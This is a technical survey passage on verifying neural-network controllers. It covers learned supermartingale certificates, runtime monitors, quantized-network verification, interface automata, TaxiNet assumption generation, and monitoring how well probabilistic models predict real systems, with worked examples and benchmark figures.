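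This type of certificate combines two older ones. Ranking supermartingales, which researchers first used to prove that randomised programs terminate, show that a system reaches its target with probability 1. Stochastic barrier functions show that it probably stays safe.

Žikelić and colleagues first train the controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering an unsafe state. A learner then adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a stored set of states. A verifier searches the whole state space for remaining violations, and the certificate is a proof if there are none. Otherwise, the violating states are added to the training data and the loop repeats.

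### How a finite grid covers all states

The verifier cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks the expected decrease at the points of a grid and requires a safety margin. The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be these constants for the certificate, the controller and the physics, and let every state lie within a distance τ of some grid point.

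Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most L_V·τ. It changes the command by at most L_π·τ, and hence the next state by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ. The value of V at the next state therefore changes by at most L_V·L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ. If V is expected to fall at the grid point by more than the sum of the two changes in V,

τ·L_V·(L_f·(1 + L_π) + 1),

then it is also expected to fall at every state nearby. For the initial and unsafe states, the verifier computes bounds on V over whole grid cells.

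The expected value of V is also hard to compute, because no general formula gives a neural network's average output over random inputs. To bound it, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into small cells, bounds V on each and weights the bounds by the cells' probabilities. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* that they knew of no earlier method for this.

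A finer grid needs a smaller margin but has more points, so training also penalises large Lipschitz constants. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the test problems were accordingly small. One was a linear system with two variables, another an inverted pendulum, and in the third an agent had to pass two obstacles on its way to a target. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and each run had a limit of three hours. Žikelić and colleagues compared their certificate with one trained only to show that the system reaches the target, from which they then calculated a bound on safety:

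| Task | Highest probability proved | With the simpler certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | none |

The loop can also repair a poor controller. Žikelić and colleagues gave the three controllers very little initial training and could not verify any of them as they stood. When the loop could also change the controllers, it reached 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but it still failed on the pendulum.

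A 90% guarantee allows up to one failure in ten, which is far too many for an aircraft. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) raised the proved probability to 99.9999% on all their benchmarks, and did so faster than the methods they compared. At that level, V must reach one million on unsafe states, so the certificate must be very steep. The logarithm of V has to rise only to about 13.8, so a network that represents the logarithm can be much flatter and can be checked on a coarser grid.

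### Two different uses of a counterexample

In BLAST, a spurious counterexample shows that the model of the program is too coarse. In the learner-verifier loop, the model of the system stays the same, and a counterexample is a state where the proposed proof fails, though the controller may be safe there. BLAST can end by finding a real bug, whereas the learner-verifier loop ends with either a proof or the answer "unknown".

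BLAST's refinement also permanently rules out the spurious path. Training gives no such guarantee. Chatterjee and colleagues note that a new round may produce a worse certificate than the last, and that training may never find a valid one.

Žikelić and colleagues do not cite BLAST, so the resemblance is a parallel rather than a known influence. Chatterjee and colleagues trace the loop to counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which generates programs using a checker that returns inputs on which a proposed program fails. They also build on earlier loops that learned certificates for systems without randomness, and their contribution was to extend the approach to random disturbances.

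Henzinger made the general case for this work in July 2023 in a talk at ICALP, a theoretical computer science conference, titled *From Formal Methods for Continuous Systems to the Safety of Neural Network Controllers*. In the abstract, he noted that proofs about continuous systems rely on functions such as invariants and barrier functions, and that neural networks are a practical way to represent them. He argued that learning the controller and the certificate together leaves less for the verifier to do, and he saw "great potential for a systematic symbiosis of deep learning and formal methods".

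### Checking certificates during operation

The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is a serious objection to this programme. With 100 points per variable, a system with six variables needs 10^12 points. A single run passes through only a tiny part of that space, so Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the certificate while the system operates, and only near its current state. As in the memory-safety study, whatever the engineers could not prove in advance is checked at run time.

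Their runtime monitor needs a model of the physics and the limits on the commands, but no access to the controller. At each step it computes an over-approximation of the states the system could reach within a chosen time, such as the time a vehicle needs to stop. If these include an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the part of the safety boundary the system could reach. The certificate is a ReLU network, so the monitor can check the conditions for one on/off pattern of its neurons at a time. If a condition fails, the monitor raises a warning and a backup controller can take over.

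While the monitor raises no warning, the certificate is valid for the whole chosen period ahead, but only if each check finishes before the next observation arrives. To allow for computing time, the monitor checks two observation intervals further ahead than the period it guarantees.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a satellite that approaches another, a system with six variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier proved two small certificates correct in 50 and 253 seconds and found a fault in the largest. On a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons, it produced no result in two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead, and it found violations in both of the larger certificates. It found more when it looked further ahead. For the faulty certificate, it raised a warning in 5 of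 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second one.

The drawback is that nobody knows before deployment whether the system will stay safe. A warning helps only if a safe alternative exists, and Henzinger and colleagues concede that the warning may come too late when the system is already close to the boundary.

This monitor still assumes that the model of the physics is correct. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and tests whether V falls as it should in the real environment. One observation cannot settle this, because V only has to fall on average and may rise by chance at any step. The monitor therefore starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and at each step bets part of it that V will do worse than the certificate allows. It raises an alarm if the fortune reaches 20. If the certificate is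 valid, no betting strategy can make a profit on average, so the fortune is itself a supermartingale. By the same argument as for V, the probability of a false alarm is then at most 5%.

One of their examples is a robot that moves towards a target but slips back with probability 1/4. If the monitor's stake multiplies its fortune by 1.3 after a slip and by 0.9 after a forward step, the average factor is exactly 1 at the expected slip rate. If the ground becomes slippery and the robot slips half the time, the fortune grows by about 8% per step and typically reaches 20 after about 38 steps.

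The 5% limit covers the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the system runs. Detection has no comparable guarantee unless the violation is strong and lasts long enough. Detection also depends on how the monitor chooses its stakes. On a set of disturbed control systems, a monitor that gave more weight to past observations from nearby states raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for one that weighted all observations equally. When a building lost 8% of its heating, the first monitor detected the loss in all 50 runs, though only after a median of 3,043 observations, and the second never detected it. In another test, a controller lost 5% of its strength, which violated the certificate at every step, yet every monitor missed the violation in more than half of the runs. These monitors also raise an alarm only after the violation has begun, whereas the satellite monitor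 warns in advance.

### Verifying the network as deployed

Most verifiers assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers. Networks on small devices often use low-precision integers instead, a conversion called quantization. In *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Mirco Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner studied how quantization affects a classifier's robustness, meaning that small changes to its input do not change its answer. They found that proving the real-valued network robust does not guarantee that the quantized one is, and that adding bits can make a robust network fragile again.

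Simple rounding shows how this can happen. A weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.5 with one binary digit after the point, 0.25 with two and 0.375 with three. If the correct answer requires a value above 0.3, the two-digit version fails while the one-digit version succeeds.

The researchers therefore verified the exact integer calculation with a constraint solver that works on bits. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that this task is PSPACE-hard when the requirement is also stated in terms of bits, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. It is probably harder than verifying the real-valued network, which is in NP. They nevertheless made the solver up to a thousand times faster on their benchmarks. In 2023, Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Daniela Rus used bounds that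 account for the rounding to train quantized networks whose robustness is easier to prove.

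## Interfaces, quantitative verification and runtime monitoring

The proofs in the previous sections require a mathematical description of every part of the closed loop. Nobody can write one for a camera and a network that estimates an aircraft's position from the camera's images, because the images depend on the light, the weather and whatever else is in view. An engineer can still work out what the rest of the system requires from such a network, and check during operation whether the network provides it. Henzinger worked on both tasks, first for ordinary software and later for systems with learned parts.

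### Compatible interfaces

An interface describes what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. De Alfaro and Henzinger (2001), in *Interface theories for component-based design*, distinguish it from a component model, which specifies how a component behaves in any environment. That year they also introduced interface automata, finite graphs whose steps are inputs, outputs and internal actions. As *Modal Interface Automata* (2013) explains, a component cannot refuse an input, and an unexpected input counts as a failure of the whole system. If a state has no step for some input, the environment must not send that input in that state.

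In his 2004 lecture slides, Henzinger, in *Interface-based Design*, uses a component that sends messages over an unreliable channel. A user program hands it a message. The component transmits the message and waits for the channel to report success or failure. After a success it answers "ok" to the user program. After a failure it transmits once more, and if that fails too, it answers "fail". The user program has a step for "ok" but none for "fail". An algorithm checks whether the two fit together:

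1. Combine the two automata into one, in which each state pairs a state of the component with a state of the user program.
2. Mark every state where one side can produce an output that the other does not accept. Here there is one, just after the second failure.
3. Mark every state from which an output or internal action leads to a marked state, since the environment cannot prevent such a step. Repeat until nothing changes. Here no further state qualifies, because only a report from the channel leads to the marked state.
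4. Delete the marked states. If the initial state is among them, the components are incompatible. Otherwise the remaining automaton is their joint interface.

De Alfaro and Henzinger accept two components if some environment lets them work together. Here, the joint interface has no step for a second consecutive failure, so the pair works with any channel that never fails twice in a row. Neither component's own interface contained that assumption. A check that required the components to work in every environment would have rejected the pair, because some channels do.

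A replacement for a component must accept every input that the original accepts, and may accept more, but it may produce only outputs that the original could have produced. In Henzinger's example, a new version adds an input, "once", which makes it transmit a message only one time. This replacement is valid because old user programs never send "once" and the answers are still "ok" and "fail". A version that could also answer "delayed" would not be valid, because a user program might not handle that answer.

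If two interfaces are compatible, separate teams can replace both sides under this rule and the results will still be compatible. *Interface-based design* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2005) calls this independent implementability. The checks on interfaces take at most quadratic time. The problem of checking whether a program's code follows its interface is undecidable, and Henzinger assigns that task to BLAST in his slides.

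### What a controller needs from a perception network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derived an assumption of this kind for TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network in an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

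Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled the controller and the aircraft as a finite graph, leaving out the network and the camera. They divided the taxiway into three zones (left, centre and right) and the heading into three ranges (left, straight and right), which gives nine possible estimates. With correct estimates, the model never reaches an unsafe state. They then allowed any estimate at any time and computed the weakest assumption, which permits exactly those sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. As in the message example, the algorithm works backwards from the errors and forbids the inputs that lead to them.

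Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand zone and heading further right, so it must turn left at once. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates: "centre, heading right", "right, straight" and "right, heading right". Only the last is correct, but the computed rule accepts all three because each results in the safe turn. Engineers can test the network against this rule on any picture for which they know the aircraft's true position, and the project's industry partner uses such rules to help write requirements for the network.

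The aircraft's true position is not available during operation, so the network estimates it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second assumption that uses only these estimates and can serve as a runtime monitor. It had 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. When they divided the estimates more finely, into 303 possible values, the assumption had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

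This monitor does not need the true position because the modelled aircraft starts on the centre line and each command moves it to exactly one next state. The estimates so far therefore determine its position in the model. On a real taxiway, wind or a wet surface could put the aircraft somewhere else, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The monitor can also interrupt operation often. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 pictures to measure how often it confuses one zone or heading with another. In their published model, an aircraft pointing straight along the centre line makes a needless right turn with a probability of about 0.29 per step. It then has to turn left, but the next estimate triggers a left turn with a probability of only 0.74, and otherwise the monitor aborts. They tested two versions of the network. For both, the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the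 system keeps running, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

The TaxiNet paper parallels work on interface theories but does not cite it. It adapts an algorithm that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002 in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*. They cite both 2001 papers by de Alfaro and Henzinger for "a similar observation", that expecting a component to work in every environment is too pessimistic. They do not present their algorithm as derived from those papers, and they name older problems, such as constructing a missing module, as the most closely related. Emmi, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu later connected the two lines of research in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Interface Automata* (2008), which automated the search for assumptions in de Alfaro and Henzinger's formalism.

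Giannakopoulou and colleagues also point out that a computed assumption can be useless. For instance, if a component is safe only when its environment holds a lock forever, the component is faulty.

### Numbers in place of yes or no

Interfaces can include quantities. In Henzinger's slides, a printer and a fax machine each use one unit of a shared resource while they work. If only one unit exists, it is an error for both to be busy at once, so the joint interface accepts no fax during a print job. The same approach can find the smallest battery that lets a system complete its task.

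Krishnendu Chatterjee, Laurent Doyen and Henzinger developed a general theory in *Quantitative Languages* (2008). An ordinary requirement divides behaviours into allowed and forbidden ones, whereas a quantitative language gives every infinite behaviour a number. Each step of an automaton has a value, and a rule combines the values v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on. One such rule is the long-run average. Another is the discounted sum, in which later steps count for less:

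v₀ + λv₁ + λ²v₂ + λ³v₃ + …, where λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a lost message counts as 1 and a delivered one as 0, so lower values are better. One system loses its first ten messages and none after that, while another loses every hundredth message forever. The first has the better long-run average, 0 against 0.01, but the second has the better discounted sum with λ = 0.9, about 0.00003 against 6.5. To choose between the two measures, the engineer has to decide whether early losses or recurring ones matter more.

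For both rules, an algorithm can efficiently find the highest value that any behaviour of an automaton achieves. It is harder to decide whether one automaton ever gives a behaviour a higher value than another does. This is still easy if the second automaton has only one run for each behaviour. If it can have several runs and the best one counts, the problem is undecidable for long-run averages, as Aldric Degorre and colleagues proved in 2010. For discounted sums, Udi Boker and Henzinger showed that it is decidable when 1/λ is a whole number. The general case was still open in 2015, when Boker, Henzinger and Jan Otop linked it to the question of whether some infinite sequence of two given values has exactly a given discounted sum.

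*Interface Simulation Distances* (2012), which Henzinger co-wrote, measures how far a replacement component departs from its specification. In one example, the specification describes a component that may retry a message without limit. One implementation tries once before it reports a failure, and another tries twice. Both depart from the specification, but the one that tries twice has the smaller distance. If the channel never failed, both distances would be zero.

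### Inputs unlike the training data

A perception network also depends on its inputs resembling its training data, which no controller enforces. A classifier trained on ten kinds of road sign will assign an eleventh kind to one of the ten, often with high confidence. In *Outside the Box* (2020), Henzinger, Anna Lukina and Christian Schilling therefore monitored the network's hidden layers instead of its confidence.

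After training, their method records the range of values that each monitored neuron takes on the training examples of a class. These ranges form a box. If the values for a new input fall outside the box of the predicted class, the monitor raises a warning. Suppose that for all training pictures of stop signs, one neuron stays between 0 and 1 and another between 2 and 3. If the network classifies a new picture as a stop sign but the neurons give 0.5 and 4.1, the monitor raises a warning because the second value is out of range. One large box can include large regions with no training examples, so the method groups similar examples and draws a smaller box around each group.

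The researchers trained image classifiers on some of the classes in standard data sets and used the remaining classes as unknown inputs. The monitor detected unknown classes with little computation. Users could enlarge the boxes to reduce false warnings, but the monitor would then miss more unknown inputs. It cannot prove that a classification is right or wrong, since a misclassified picture can produce values inside the box and an ordinary one can produce values outside it.

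A fixed monitor also becomes outdated when the network learns new classes. In *Into the Unknown* (2021), the same three researchers added a human who labels some of the suspicious inputs. The system uses the labels to adapt the monitor and retrain the network. Their monitor also measures distance instead of testing whether an input lies inside a box.

### Alignment monitoring

Model checking proves properties of a model, and the real system may differ from that model. The TaxiNet monitor and the closed-loop proofs for neural controllers share this weakness. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) measure the difference while the system runs. They call a probabilistic model "well aligned", in a sense unrelated to an AI's values, if it accurately predicts what the real system does next.

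Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state. The monitor then observes the next state and scores the prediction. One of the paper's scoring rules is the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between each state's predicted probability and its outcome (1 for the state that occurred, 0 for all others). A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

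Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 on every toss. A model with the correct 0.7 scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 on heads and 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 on tails, so its expected score is

0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42.

A model that predicts q has an expected score of 0.42 + 2(q − 0.7)², so no prediction does better on average than the true probability, 0.7. Henzinger and colleagues require this property of every scoring rule because otherwise a wrong model could score better than the right one.

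The monitor cannot calculate the expected score, because it does not know the coin's true probability. It averages the observed scores instead and reports an interval around that average. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable at one moment chosen in advance, but a monitor reports after every step, and over a long run some of its intervals would almost certainly be wrong. Henzinger and colleagues use wider intervals, based on methods by Steven Howard, Yo Joong Choe, Aaditya Ramdas and others for evaluating forecasters. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval the monitor ever reports contains the true average expected score up to that time. After t steps, the interval extends in each direction by

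(√(2.13·N·g + 1.76·σ²·g²) + 1.33·σ·g) / t.

Here N measures how much the scores have fluctuated so far, σ is the range of the scoring rule (2 for the Brier score), and g depends on δ and grows very slowly with N. For the correct model of the coin and δ = 5%, the interval extends about 0.37 in each direction after 100 tosses, 0.07 after 1,000 and 0.018 after 10,000. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the real system works, and it holds even if the system's probabilities change over time.

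### Comparing two models

A score is hard to interpret alone, because 0.50 could come from a poor model of the biased coin or a perfect model of a fair one. Henzinger and colleagues therefore offer a second monitor that scores two models on the same observations and computes an interval for the average difference. If the whole interval is below zero, the first model has predicted better so far, and if it is above zero, the second has. While the interval contains zero, the monitor gives no verdict. For the two models of the coin, the expected difference is 0.08, and with δ = 5% a typical run reaches a verdict after about 1,300 tosses.

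Henzinger and colleagues tested the comparison on eight systems from a standard collection of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance. They added a 1% chance of a restart to every state and then distorted each chain in two ways. The milder distortion adds a little noise to the probabilities. The second replaces every probability by its inverse and rescales, so rare events become common. If a state has two successors at 49.5% each and a 1% chance of a restart, the second distortion raises the chance of a restart to 96%.

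They compared the distorted models with the true chain and with three cruder references. The results for a chain that simulates a die, averaged over five runs of 1,000 steps, are typical in that closer models take longer to tell apart:

| Reference model | Model with noise | Model with inverted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| True chain | no verdict in 1,000 steps | worse, after 31 steps |
| Halfway between the true chain and the next row | better, after 540 | worse, after 32 |
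| Equal chances for all successors that can occur | better, after 120 | worse, after 34 |
| Equal chances for all states | better, after 63 | worse, after 50 |

Across all eight chains, the monitor identified the inverted model as the worse one within 80 steps on average, even against a reference that assigned every state equal probability. For the noisy models, it reached a verdict in 28 of 32 comparisons, after 63 to 562 steps.

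The single-model monitor is also fast, and it stores only three numbers however long the system has run. On a laptop chip, each step took about 200 microseconds with 10 possible outcomes and about 260 with a million. In principle the time grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, so most of the time at these sizes must be fixed overhead.

### Errors that matter for the proof

An average weights all prediction errors equally, but a proof may depend on a few predictions being right. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives the system a 90% chance of staying safe forever because the system should eventually enter a group of safe states that it can never leave. The real system can leave that group, so its chance of staying safe forever is 0. One observed exit refutes the proof but would barely change the average error over thousands of steps.

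A third monitor lets the user give such transitions more weight. The weights can also prevent irrelevant alarms. In another example, a model of bank loans has the wrong proportion of applicants from two groups but the right approval rate for each, so a proof about the difference between the approval rates is still valid. The ordinary monitor detects the misalignment, but one that counts only predictions about approval does not. The weighted intervals narrow more slowly, and Henzinger and colleagues have no systematic way to derive the weights from a requirement.

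The verdict covers only past predictions, and without assumptions about the environment, a long record of good ones does not guarantee the next. A long record can also delay the detection of a change, because the monitor averages over the whole run. Suppose the model of the biased coin is correct for 10,000 tosses, and then the probability of heads drops to 0.3. The monitor typically needs nearly 600 more tosses before its interval excludes 0.42, the score of a correct model. A monitor that started at the moment of the change would need about 120.

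The monitor must also observe the system's full state after every step. An aircraft that relies on TaxiNet could not use the monitor directly, because the aircraft has only the network's estimates of its position. Henzinger and colleagues leave partial observation to future work. So far they have tested the method on Markov chains and small constructed examples, not on a system with a neural network.
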